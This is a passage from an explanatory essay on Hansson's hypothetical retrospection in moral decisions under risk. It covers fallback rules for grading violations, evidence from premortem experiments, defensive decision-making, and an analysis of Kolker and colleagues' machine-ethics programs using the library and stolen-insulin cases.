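The chooser had the same options and evidence in every branch, but f can still vary between viewpoints, perhaps because different people have a complaint in different branches. The 200 patients left below the dam have one if it breaks, and the intensive care patients who died while being moved have one if it holds. So f can be read as the strength of the complaints that people in a branch could justifiably make, given what the chooser knew.

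In an invented example, theft will close a factory unless the owner stops it, and the owner has found only two ways to stop it. Option A, locking the rear fire exit at night, carries a 1% chance that a fire will trap the night workers, a violation the owner grades 6. Option B, having guards search the staff, carries a 60% chance that they will wrongly accuse someone, who will lose their job, a violation the owner grades 3. Neither option involves a violation in any other branch.

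| Option | Largest violation | Chance of an indefensible branch | Violation × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lock the exit | 6 | 1% | 0.06 |
| B: search the staff | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |

Hansson's rule leads to B, while a rule that minimises the chance of ending up in an indefensible branch leads to A. Kolker and colleagues use a rule of this second kind in their program.

Minimising the chance of a violation ignores how serious the violation is. By that standard, a 50% chance of killing someone is better than the certainty of breaking a promise to have lunch. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, discusses a related case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can give a patient one of three treatments. One of the first two would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The third is safe and would cure him almost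 entirely. The doctor should clearly give the third, even though it is certain to be the wrong choice when judged with full knowledge, since one of the others would have been better.

Hansson's judge would accept the safe treatment in this case, since on the evidence available it is defensible whatever happens. Hurka reports Peter Graham's solution, which is to minimise the *expected seriousness* of one's wrongdoing. This avoids the flaw, but it still selects A in the factory case, because A's expected seriousness is 0.06, which is less than 1.8.

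B seems the better answer if the owner has graded properly. A grade of 6 should mean that locking the exit is still a serious wrong even after the owner has pointed out that a fire was improbable. Multiplying that 6 by 1% would count the low probability twice. If the 6 only measures how terrible the deaths would be, the owner has not yet taken that improbability into account and should grade again.

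### Improbable branches and maximin

The fallback rule resembles *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the earlier factory example, the worst losses were 100 with no protection, 41 with the alarm and 15 with sprinklers. Maximin therefore leads to choosing sprinklers, as minimax regret does, even if the chance of a fire is one in a million.

Hansson says his rule differs from standard maximin because each value of f already accounts for the probabilities known at the time. If the chance of a fire were one in a million, most people would think an owner without sprinklers had done nothing wrong. The value of f after a fire would then be 0, and the owner would not need the fallback rule.

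This reply works only if the chooser grades an option less severely as the harm becomes less probable. Someone who thinks any risk of death is absolutely forbidden would give a one in a billion chance the same grade as a certainty. Almost every option could lead to somebody's death, so almost all would get the worst grade, and the rule could not choose between them. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, found a similar problem with maximin, since people have to exclude far-fetched scenarios but can hardly find a principled place to draw the line. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers ignoring improbable outcomes as a response to this absolutism, and discusses thresholds that depend on how one divides up the outcomes. An owner could exploit such a threshold by dividing the fire by cause, as before, so the locked exit should get a single grade based on the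 combined probability.

*The Limits of Precaution* also warns that decisions that are each cautious may be incautious when taken together. Suppose a company has 100 factories like this one. If every manager chose B, about 60 factories would wrongly dismiss someone. If every manager chose A, there would be a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one fire that trapped workers. The directors need to grade each policy for the whole company rather than reuse the single factory's grades of 6 and 3. Sixty unjust dismissals are much worse than one, but trapping workers has also become probable, so the directors can no longer defend the locked exits by saying that a fire was unlikely.

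### Whether this is expected utility in disguise

If probabilities influence the grades, a critic may suspect that the fallback rule is just expected utility under another name. For one kind of judge, the method does give the same results. Suppose someone believes that the only moral requirement is to maximise expected utility, and grades each option by how far it falls short:

f(a, v) = (highest expected utility of any option) − (expected utility of a).

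This is the same at every viewpoint. The option with the highest expected utility gets 0 everywhere and passes the main rule, so this judge never faces a dilemma or uses the fallback rule.

The rules can differ for other judges, because expected utility adds up an option's possible losses, while the fallback rule depends only on its largest violation. It would still be a mistake to calculate f by multiplying the seriousness of a violation by its probability. Suppose one option has ten equally likely branches, each with a violation of seriousness 20, and another has a 10% chance of a violation of seriousness 50 and no other violations. The products are 2 for each branch of the first option and 5 for the bad branch of the second, so a chooser following the fallback rule would pick the first, which is certain to wrong someone. But if the chooser split the 10% branch into five branches of 2%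 each, each product would be only 1, and the chooser would pick the second option instead. The chooser can avoid this problem by grading violations by the strength of the complaint, with the odds counted as part of the defence, as long as branches that raise the same complaint are combined.

### Comparing one violation with another

The fallback rule needs less information than Graham's. It uses only the order of the grades, so B would still win if the owner graded A's violation 600 instead of 6. To calculate expected seriousness, the owner would have to know how many times worse one violation is than another.

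But this also means that B would win if A's violation were 3.1. When the grades are that close, the rule gives far too much weight to a difference the owner could hardly be sure of, and the difference between 1% and 60% should probably decide. The formula also doesn't break exact ties. If one option has a 1% chance of a violation of 3 and another has a violation of 3 in every branch, it permits either. Hansson's more general advice, to avoid options inferior to another, seems to favour the one with the 1% chance.

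Even ranking violations by severity can be difficult. Trapping workers in a fire is clearly worse than wrongly dismissing one of them, but it is much harder to say whether breaking a promise to a village is worse than destroying a species. If a chooser can't compare two violations, the chooser can't apply the rule. Hansson noted the same limit on maximin, which people can apply only when they can tell which outcome is worst. Some Stoics thought that all moral wrongs were equal. On their view, f could take only two values, and all options that failed in at least one future would tie.

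People who agree that wrongs differ in seriousness may still grade them differently. Hurka compares two methods for cases in which an act violates one duty but fulfils another. On the *absolute strength* view, the seriousness of the wrong depends only on the strength of the duty violated. On the *gap* view, it is that strength minus the strength of the duty fulfilled. In his example, one act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. If these were the worst violations of two options, the fallback rule would choose the second option on the absolute strength view (6 against 10) and the first on the gap view (4 against 5).

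| Method of grading | First option | Second option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute strength | 10 | 6 | Second |
| Gap | 4 | 5 | First |

Hurka thinks the gap view is better for duties to do good. Someone who ought to save ten people from drowning, but saves only six to avoid missing the start of a television programme, has done less wrong than someone who saves nobody. For duties not to harm people, he leans towards absolute strength. If a doctor kills a homeless person and uses the organs to save five patients, saving them does not seem to make the doctor much less guilty.

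The choice of method can determine whether there seems to be a dilemma. Hurka's example is Agamemnon, who must kill his daughter for the Greek fleet to sail to Troy. If his duties as a father and as a commander are equally strong, there is nothing seriously wrong with either choice on the gap view, but there is something terribly wrong with both on the absolute strength view.

Another possible grading comes from Gustafsson, who argues in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better* that an act's wrongness depends partly on how much worse its consequences are than those of the alternatives, and partly on how hard it would be to do better. On this view, an owner who locks a fire exit does more wrong if an alarmed door would stop thieves just as well, and a manager who fails to save patients does less wrong if saving them would have required a very difficult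 evacuation. Public decisions raise broader disagreements. Van de Poel (2025) points out that governments may be morally uncertain about whether to seek the greatest good for the greatest number, and how to weigh individual liberties or the interests of different groups.

Someone undecided between moral views might give more weight to the one on which a mistake would be more serious. Andrew Sepielli, whom Hurka discusses, has defended this approach. If an option is slightly wrong on one view and the alternative is gravely wrong on another, it may be right to take the first option even if the first view is somewhat more likely to be true. But this requires a common scale of wrongness for the two views, and it is unclear how to construct one.

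So the fallback rule does not give one answer that everyone must accept. Expected utility has a similar problem when people disagree about utilities, but with the fallback rule they can also disagree about how much a low probability excuses a bad outcome. The rule does make the disagreement more specific. Two directors who both know the odds of a fire can argue about whether locking the exit is worse than accusing an innocent worker, and why.

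### When several options pass

In the opposite case, more than one option is defensible from every viewpoint. The main rule then permits any of them, and Hansson accepts that some may be morally better than others.

This leaves less freedom than it may seem. Suppose two alarms cost the same and are equally easy to install, but one gives workers an extra minute to escape. An owner who bought the slower one could not defend that choice to a worker who needed the minute. Hypothetical retrospection compares each option with its alternatives, so the slower alarm fails. The method leaves the choice open mainly when a better result for one person would make someone else worse off, and neither choice would give anyone a justified complaint.

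The chooser can then use another method. If both the alarm and the sprinklers are defensible, the owner may reasonably choose the alarm because its expected loss is 1.4 units, compared with 10.05 for the sprinklers. The objection to expected utility would not apply here, because the main rule has already excluded leaving workers unprotected. An owner who would rather spend more on sprinklers may also do so.

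### What the chooser still owes

Taking the least bad option does not end the chooser's obligations. Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, have argued that whatever people in a dilemma do, they rightly feel guilty, and that this guilt shows they have done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an opponent's reply that an army medic who saves a soldier's life by amputating his leg with too little anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. Insisting that someone in a dilemma should feel guilt rather than regret assumes that they have done wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

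People can also owe something without having done wrong, like the owner whose alarm did not save a worker. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up in some way to the person they made the promise to. A coach who rightly picks one player should still encourage the one left out. The hospital manager therefore owes the bereaved families an explanation and help even if there are no real dilemmas.

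Anyone who relies on the fallback rule has given the chosen option a grade above 0, and so has already admitted that someone could have a justified complaint against them. If that person is then harmed, the chooser should apologise for wronging them. It would be dishonest to offer only sympathy for bad luck.

In *Rights, risks, and residual obligations* (2001), Hansson and Peterson list the main obligations of those who impose risks: to offer compensation, keep people informed, make improvements, try to learn more about the danger and take the right attitude. In *On the application of rights-based moral theories to siting controversies* (2004), they apply the same list to disputes about where to build hazardous plants. If the manager decides that everyone should stay, she could act on these obligations by telling the patients about the crack, paying engineers to watch it, and looking for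 nurses who could make a partial evacuation possible.

Several of these duties begin long before anyone is harmed. Hansson and Peterson argue that fulfilling them is essential to making it acceptable to expose others to risk. The manager should therefore grade "stay and monitor the dam" separately from "stay and hope". The first is much easier to defend, provided the monitoring will really take place. Compensation can also lower a grade, but only to a limited extent, because nobody can compensate people who have died.

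### Recording and testing the answer

A chooser who uses the fallback rule should write down, before the outcome is known:

- the options, including those that were rejected as impossible and why
- the viewpoint from which each option is hardest to defend, and who would have a complaint there
- the probability of that complaint arising, and how far it lowered the grade
- the reason for ranking one violation above another
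- what the chooser will owe to the people who are harmed.

The factory owner can use the record to check whether the answer depends on a doubtful judgment. B remains the answer as long as a 1 in 100 chance of trapping workers is a worse violation than a probable unjust dismissal. The owner can ask a night worker and a member of the day staff to rank the two violations separately, without telling them which option the rule would then select.

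The hospital manager's answer is much less secure, because different ways of grading or choosing give different results. If everyone stays, there is a 1% chance of having to face bereaved families. If everyone moves, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one intensive care patient will die.

| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Minimise the strongest complaint of any one person, judged by their risk beforehand | Stay |
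| Minimise the number of deaths in the worst branch | Move |
| Minimise the chance of facing a bereaved family | Stay |
| Minimise expected deaths | Tie |

The manager should not pick a method because it supports the option they already prefer. A result like this is a reason to look harder for another option, such as borrowing nurses, that would do well by all four methods. The manager can also ask the intensive care patients, or the relatives of those who are too ill, whether they agree to the move. A patient who agrees for the sake of the others has a much weaker complaint if the move goes badly, and a refusal is a strong reason to keep looking.

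## Checking whether the exercise improves decisions

The hospital manager already knows about the crack in the dam, the chance that it will break and the danger of moving the intensive care patients. When she imagines looking back after a flood, she can use only that knowledge and her present values. So it is not obvious why she should imagine looking back instead of comparing the options directly.

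### The redundancy objection

Hansson raises this objection himself. He replies that imagined hindsight makes reflection more serious and concrete, which can change its result. He compares this to considering a decision from the point of view of the other people it concerns, which can also help.

The objection is right about what makes a choice permissible. Two people who reasoned perfectly from the same evidence and values would reach the same verdict, even if only one of them had imagined a flood first. Hansson's reply is about people who reason imperfectly. They may find a mistake by going over the same information in a different way, just as someone may catch an error in a sum by adding the column from bottom to top.

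Whether the method finds mistakes is an empirical question, and Hansson had no data from its use. He therefore left open whether it would help people agree on controversial decisions. He was hopeful because, after an accident, people mostly argue about who should have acted, not about what they should have done. This is weak support, since hindsight bias may partly explain why people agree about what should have been done.

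No experiment since 2007 appears to have compared people who follow Hansson's whole procedure with people who judge the options directly. Researchers have implemented the method in software, but that cannot show whether it helps people think. The closest evidence comes from psychologists who asked people to imagine that an event had already happened.

### Certainty or looking back

Someone who looks back on an event, unlike someone who looks ahead to it, knows that it happened and sees it as past. In *Back to the future* (1989), Mitchell, Russo and Pennington separated the effects of certainty and time perspective and found that only certainty mattered. In *The premortem*, Collins reports that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

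Later writers have misdescribed this figure. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised a planning exercise based on the idea, described the result in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) as a 30% gain in the ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of a health centre's programme to help smokers quit, describes it as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying the outcomes themselves. The original result supports neither claim. If a safety team lists thirteen causes of a fire instead of ten, the three extra causes may be trivial, and the team is not necessarily better at predicting whether there will be a fire.

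The result also partly supports the redundancy objection. A factory owner may not need to picture standing in the ruins next year. It may be enough to assume that a fire is certain and explain why the workers didn't get out. But the owner would still be treating one branch as real, which is different from weighing the chance of a fire against the price of an alarm.

Explaining a single imagined outcome can make it seem too likely. Experimenters have reduced this error by asking people to explain two possible outcomes. The second did not have to be the opposite of the first, but the reduction depended on how plausible it was. This favours Hansson's use of several branches over an exercise in which people imagine only a disaster.

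### Tests of the premortem

In Klein's exercise, the premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. Each member writes down every reason they can think of, and the members then take turns reading one out until all the reasons are listed. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

A premortem resembles Hansson's search for the branch that is hardest to defend. But in a premortem the team usually has a plan already, does not compare it with alternatives, and asks why it failed in an imagined future, not whether choosing it was wrong.

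Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed, as in a premortem, lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. The premortem and cons-only groups both looked for faults, but only the premortem group assumed that the plan had failed, so that assumption seems to add something to direct criticism. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

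However, lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. If a plan has a 60% chance of success, someone whose confidence falls from 80% to 65% has become more accurate, but someone whose confidence falls from 60% to 45% has become less accurate. Nobody carried out the lockdown plan, so the experiment can't show whether participants became more or less accurate.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) also measured confidence. They gave 53 students a plan for responding to a possible breach of their university's computer network. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the group that imagined failure than in the other two, with an effect of 0.81 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 43 students, there was no significant difference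 between doing a premortem alone and doing one in a group, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

That second result matters to a factory owner who decides alone, because some of a premortem's benefit may come from letting people say what they already know. In one of Klein's examples, a team was designing software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention. Imagining a failure gave the team member an excuse to speak. An owner with nobody to consult would not get this benefit.

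In 2016, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff ran a test that came closer to measuring the quality of the reasons. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique each team had used. Collins reports that the premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both measures and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding serious risks that people had missed in the real project on which the scenario was based. These results are encouraging, but the study included only about 20 teams.

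In a field experiment, teams drawn from 52 US Army cadets planned and carried out six timed exercises, half of them after a premortem and half after a standard military review. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer. Other experiments compared the premortem with asking people to think of the worst case, a fairer comparison than doing nothing. Among 72 people working individually, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons and solutions produced. Among 82 people with a more complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons.

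*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the largest set of studies, and its results are less favourable. In three preregistered studies and a pilot, a total of 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding. But they also blamed the failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

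Blaming outside causes can be reasonable for someone watching a basketball game, who can't control the score, but it is more worrying in someone who has set a health goal. The factory owner could similarly picture the fire, blame the electrician, and accept no responsibility. Hansson's procedure offers some protection against this because the owner must compare the decision with its alternatives, and the electrician's carelessness does not explain why there was no alarm. No one has tested whether people would follow that step honestly.

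Together, these studies suggest that assuming a failure probably helps people find problems they would otherwise miss, at least in a team with an unfamiliar plan. There is much less evidence that people then choose better, and none of the studies measured whether they chose more ethically. A direct test would give two groups the same options and evidence, but ask only one group to judge the options from several imagined futures. Assessors who did not know which group had made each choice could then evaluate the choices and the reasons for them.

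### Choosing what is easiest to defend

The exercise could also make decisions worse. Hansson advises risk managers to make a decision they can defend even if an accident happens. They can easily take this as advice to protect themselves. An option that is easy to defend to a court or a boss may still be worse for the people it affects.

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019), in *C. Y. A.*, call a decision *defensive* if a manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but chooses another to protect themselves from personal consequences. They surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about their ten most important decisions of the past year. On average, the managers said about a quarter of these were defensive, and 80% reported at least one. The true share could be higher, because the definition leaves out cases where managers have persuaded themselves that the safe choice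 is also the best.

Doctors report similar behaviour. Studdert, Mello, Sage and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties where lawsuits are common (*Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, 2005), and 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Many ordered tests that patients did not need, and some avoided patients with complicated problems. The cost of malpractice insurance was a political issue at the time, so doctors had a motive to exaggerate. Even so, fear of lawsuits probably had some effect on what they ordered.

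An invented example shows how defensive medicine differs from hypothetical retrospection. Suppose that scanning 10,000 patients with ordinary headaches would find one treatable tumour that doctors would otherwise miss, but would also lead to needless operations that seriously harm three people. A doctor who doesn't scan may later face the family of the patient with the tumour, while one who scans everyone will probably face nobody, because the three injured patients will believe they needed surgery. A doctor worried about complaints therefore orders the scans. A doctor who follows Hansson has to look for the future in which scanning is hardest to defend, which means imagining an injured patient who knows the figures.

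Group exercises can lead to the same excessive caution. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that participants in government premortems may use them to weaken a strategy, or to delay it in a futile effort to remove all risk. They add that a plan with very little risk may also achieve very little.

### Answering for the process or the result

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research that helps to explain when expecting to justify a decision improves it. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards its view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for justifications. People think more self-critically if they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know and that cares about how they reached the decision.

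Hypothetical retrospection provides the right kind of accountability in two respects, since it happens before the decision and concerns the reasoning behind it. But the judge is imaginary and shares the chooser's values, so the chooser may easily guess what the judge wants to hear. A factory owner would do better to explain the decision to a real person whose reaction is harder to predict, such as a night worker or an engineer from another firm.

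Being accountable for the process also makes it easier to admit a mistake. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, had students choose which of two products should get more money, told them their choice had done badly, and then asked them to divide more money between the two. Students who expected to answer for how they made the decision put less into the failing product than those who expected to answer for how it turned out.

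But a focus on process is not always better. Chang, Atanasov, Patil and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters of world events to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for reasoning well, and the gap grew over time. However, those held accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge. Holding forecasters accountable for both combined some of the advantages.

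The forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they were right, but a factory owner has one building and, in the earlier figures, a 1 in 100 chance of a fire. Someone who judged owners only by results would find no fault with 99 out of 100 owners who left their workers without an alarm. For rare disasters, one has to judge the owner's reasoning. For frequent events, such as false alarms or failed equipment tests, one should also check whether the owner's estimates were accurate.

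### Signs of self-protection

To check whether someone used the method seriously, an outsider can first compare the date of the exercise with the date of the decision. If the owner imagined the fire only after ordering the equipment, the exercise could hardly have influenced the choice. The outsider can also look at a series of decisions. If a company has held forty retrospections without adding an option, changing a plan or looking up a missing fact, it is probably treating them as a formality.

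Looking at whose complaints the chooser considered can also help show whether the search was honest or self-protective. People protecting themselves concentrate on those who can sue, dismiss or embarrass them. An honest search includes people who may never discover that the decision harmed them, such as patients who had needless operations, and futures in which caution caused harm.

The outsider can also examine the causes the chooser lists for an imagined failure. If Gandhi's results carry over to managers, a list that mentions only suppliers, regulators and bad weather should arouse suspicion. The outsider can then ask the chooser to name one cause they could have prevented and explain what they did about it. The outsider can also check spending, which is harder to fake than a list. An owner who pays for warning signs and signed waivers, but not for a working alarm, is mainly protecting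 themselves against legal claims.

Written records help with all of these checks, but they can make people less frank. Miller and Rosenblum held their government premortems in a trusted group and without a written record, partly because they feared leaks. A reasonable compromise is to record every serious doubt but not who raised it.

Finally, the outsider can ask the chooser which option they would have taken if nobody could blame them for the result. A doctor who answers "I wouldn't have ordered the scan" has admitted to a defensive decision. A factory owner who says they would have skipped the alarm has admitted that only the fear of blame made them protect the workers. The alarm was still the right choice, but the owner may well leave the workers unprotected the next time a danger is easy to hide.

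## Programming the method into a machine

A computer program needs exact instructions for comparing branches, and Hansson does not give any. Kolker and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Manchester, wrote such instructions in 2023. Their program is *top-down*, meaning that programmers write moral principles into it instead of training it on examples of human decisions. Most earlier programs for ethical decisions either gave each action a single certain result or maximised expected utility.

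### Two questions about each pair of branches

The program starts with a list of options and the branches that could follow each one, with their probabilities. For each branch, it produces an argument that the option was acceptable, given that it led to these results with this probability. It then compares the branch with every branch of every other option. The argument fails if, for some moral principle, the answer to both of these questions is yes:

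1. Did this branch violate the principle when the other branch did not?
2. Was a violation more probable under this option than under the other one?

The second question implements Hansson's ban on hindsight. A bad result counts against an option only if the chooser could have known beforehand that another option was less likely to lead to it. For a utilitarian principle, the first question is whether the other branch had a higher utility, and the second is whether the other option had a higher expected utility.

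An option's *acceptability* is the total probability of the branches whose arguments survive. The program selects an option with the highest acceptability.

In an example adapted from Hansson, someone can either take an apple or toss a coin. Heads wins a holiday in Hawaii and tails wins nothing. The argument for taking the apple fails because the coin offered an even chance of something better. Someone who tosses the coin and loses ends up with nothing, but can still defend the toss because its prospects were better. Tossing the coin therefore has an acceptability of 1, and taking the apple has an acceptability of 0.

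The program sorts utilities into classes, and anything in a higher class outweighs any amount of anything in a lower one. If holidays are in a higher class than apples, the programmer doesn't have to say how many apples a holiday is worth. Kolker and colleagues admit that this goes wrong when the chance of the holiday is tiny, because the program would still choose that chance over a lifetime's supply of apples.

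### The library case

The main test concerns an automated university library. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the system knows from other students' records that they all borrowed the same book. If it recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student will read it. A student who reads it has a 0.7 chance of passing, and one who doesn't has a 0.3 chance. Recommending the book therefore raises the chance of a pass from 0.30 to

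0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

But it uses the other students' data, and they have a 0.05 chance of finding out. The table gives every pass a utility of 1.

| What else counts | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring | Acceptability of recommending | Acceptability of ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Discovery, at −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
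| Discovery, at −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1 |
| A rule against misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.3 |

The program recommends the book in the first two cases and ignores it in the others. In the third case, the argument for recommending it holds only if the student passes and nobody finds out. The choice changes when the value assigned to discovery falls below −4.8, and it would be hard to show that −5 is a better figure than −4.

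The program also accepts probabilities in words. It uses a scale by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, on which "probably not" means 30%, give or take 10%. That margin is far larger than the difference between 0.29 and 0.30 that decides the third case.

In the first three cases, the program chooses the option with the highest expected utility, as it always will when its only principle is utilitarian and all the utilities are in one class. That option can't fail the second question. Any option with a lower expected utility must have at least one branch that is worse than the best branch of the leading option, so it always fails somewhere. For a utilitarian, the program may explain the choice better without changing it.

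The fourth case is different because recommending the book breaks the data rule in every branch. Ignoring the book is indefensible only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. Ignoring the book would still win, by 0.01 to 0, even if a student without it had only a 1 in 100 chance of passing.

The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from this description. When two branches each have a complaint against the other, the pseudocode cancels both complaints, so ignoring the book would score 1 instead of 0.3. This doesn't change the choice here, but it can in other cases. If the programmer added a rule against gambling to the first example, the apple and the coin would tie at 0 under the description, but the pseudocode would select the apple.

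### From single choices to plans

The 2023 program needs someone to supply the branches, and it handles only one decision at a time. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, by the same team, extends it to *policies*, which specify what to do in each situation at each step. The planner builds the branches from a model of how actions change the situation. It discards a policy if another is better on one moral or practical measure and at least as good on the rest, then uses the two questions to compare the remaining policies.

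The test case is Hal, the diabetic who could take his neighbour Carla's insulin. In a simple version, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before his own insulin is due to arrive.

| Policy | Both live | Only Hal dies | Only Carla dies | Both die | Expected utility, at −10 per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | −8.4 |
| Steal | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −5 |

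The planner applies a utilitarian theory and an absolute ban on stealing, with equal rank. Waiting fails on the utilitarian theory if Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. Stealing breaks the ban in every branch, so it fails with a probability of 1. The planner therefore recommends waiting, although Hal will probably die.

### What the score measures

The planner minimises a score called *non-acceptability*. The paper first defines this as the probability of reaching a branch where the policy is indefensible. It then gives a supposedly equivalent formula, which multiplies each branch's probability by the number of complaints against it and adds up the results.

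The two definitions give different scores for stealing. Waiting has three branches, because Hal can die in the first hour, die in the second or survive. In each of them there is a complaint against stealing, so the formula gives stealing a score of 3, which cannot be a probability. Waiting scores 0.84 on both definitions, because there is a complaint against waiting only in the branch where Hal steals and both live.

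The planner selects waiting either way, but counting complaints makes the result depend on how finely the programmer divides the branches. If the branch in which both live were split into four, according to how tired Hal is afterwards, waiting would score 0.84 × 4 = 3.36, and the planner would select stealing instead.

### The lost insulin experiment

In the full experiment, the delivery is 200 minutes away and Hal has a 60% chance of dying every ten minutes without insulin. If he waits, his chance of surviving is about 1 in 90 million. If he goes to Carla's house, there is a 20% chance that the police will arrest him, in which case he has to wait. In the house, he can leave a large sum of money, which has a 70% chance of covering the cost of the insulin, or a small sum, which has a 10% chance. Without her insulin, Carla has a 10% chance of dying every ten minutes.

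The moral theories are now concern for Hal alone, concern for Carla alone, a ban on stealing, and a ban on stealing without compensation. The people responsible for the system rank them, and may rank some equally. A complaint against a policy under one theory doesn't count if that policy is better under a higher-ranked theory.

| Theories and ranking | Policy selected | Expected utility for Hal | Expected utility for Carla | Non-acceptability |
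|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and the ban equal | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |
| Hal, Carla and the ban on uncompensated stealing equal | Steal and leave the large sum | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 |

The paper lists Carla below Hal in the last run, but this is probably a misprint, since 0.147 fits only if they are equal.

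The researchers suggest that the 0.109 in the first run comes from branches where Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. Their second question rules this out, because no other policy gave Hal a better chance. The figure fits the chance that Carla dies. If Hal must avoid arrest and survive two ten-minute steps before he takes the insulin, his chance of success is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. If Carla then goes without insulin for 18 steps, she has an 85% chance of dying, which gives 0.85 × 0.128 = 0.109.

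The other scores fit the same explanation. The ban on stealing raises the score by 0.128, to 0.237. With the milder ban, the score is 0.147, because only the 30% of thefts for which the money falls short are added. So the planner seems to add up the probabilities of failing under each theory, which matches neither published definition. This counts some branches twice, because Carla can die only if Hal has stolen her insulin. In the fourth run, the chance of ending in an indefensible branch is therefore 0.128, not 0.237.

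These numbers are also why the planner now favours stealing despite the ban. Waiting will almost certainly fail on Hal's account, while the theft counts against Hal only if he lives long enough to commit it. So the more likely the attempt is to fail, the less influence the ban has. If the rule were only against hitting people, Hansson's bricklayer who aims at a demonstrator but is a bad shot would benefit in the same way.

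Two more runs add the practical goal of getting Hal insulin within a budget of 18.5, where each step costs 1. The researchers want a budget because an ethical machine might otherwise never finish its task, like an investment program that gives to charity until the firm is bankrupt. Waiting for all twenty steps would cost 20, so the planner discards that policy before making any moral comparison. It then selects a policy that may involve stealing and gives it a non-acceptability of 0, even when the ban is in force. A person using Hansson's method would also have to defend the budget.

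### Where the programs depart from Hansson

Judging only from the end of each branch makes little difference here, because both programs record earlier events such as a theft. It matters more that they raise complaints separately under several moral theories. Hansson's chooser has one set of values, however mixed, and can answer a complaint about cost by pointing to the workers' safety. Kolker and colleagues illustrate their two questions with a dialogue in which the chooser gives this kind of reply, saying that the other option was more likely to break some other principle. But that reply cannot answer the second question, which is only about the principle that was broken.

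The programs also minimise the chance of an indefensible result, whereas Hansson's fallback rule compares options by how serious their worst such result is. Suppose the factory owner uses the planner to choose between the alarm and no protection, with two principles of equal rank. One is to minimise expected loss, and the other is never to leave workers in a fire without a warning. No protection violates the second principle only if there is a fire, so it scores 0.01. The alarm has a higher expected loss, and in both of its branches the owner is worse off than with no alarm and no fire, so it scores 1 and the planner chooses no protection.

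The owner can prevent this by ranking the workers' principle first, which gives the alarm a score of 0. But a strict ranking lets the smallest risk under the first principle outweigh any risk under the lower ones. With Carla ranked above Hal, the planner would let Hal die to spare her a one-in-a-million risk.

### Limits and later work

Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that their way of combining theories is simple and could produce "worst of both worlds" solutions. They also note that their program does not represent uncertainty about the utilities themselves, such as how much a holiday matters to someone whose finances are unknown. The 2025 planner uses only expected utility and absolute bans, though the researchers hope it can express richer theories.

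Computing time is another limit. The experiment took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but it had only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the planner examined at least 243 of them. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, and the planner compares the branches of each policy with those of the others. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* therefore recommends the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. For larger problems, it suggests sampling branches or looking only a few steps ahead. Sampling could easily miss the rare disasters that Hansson's search is meant to find.

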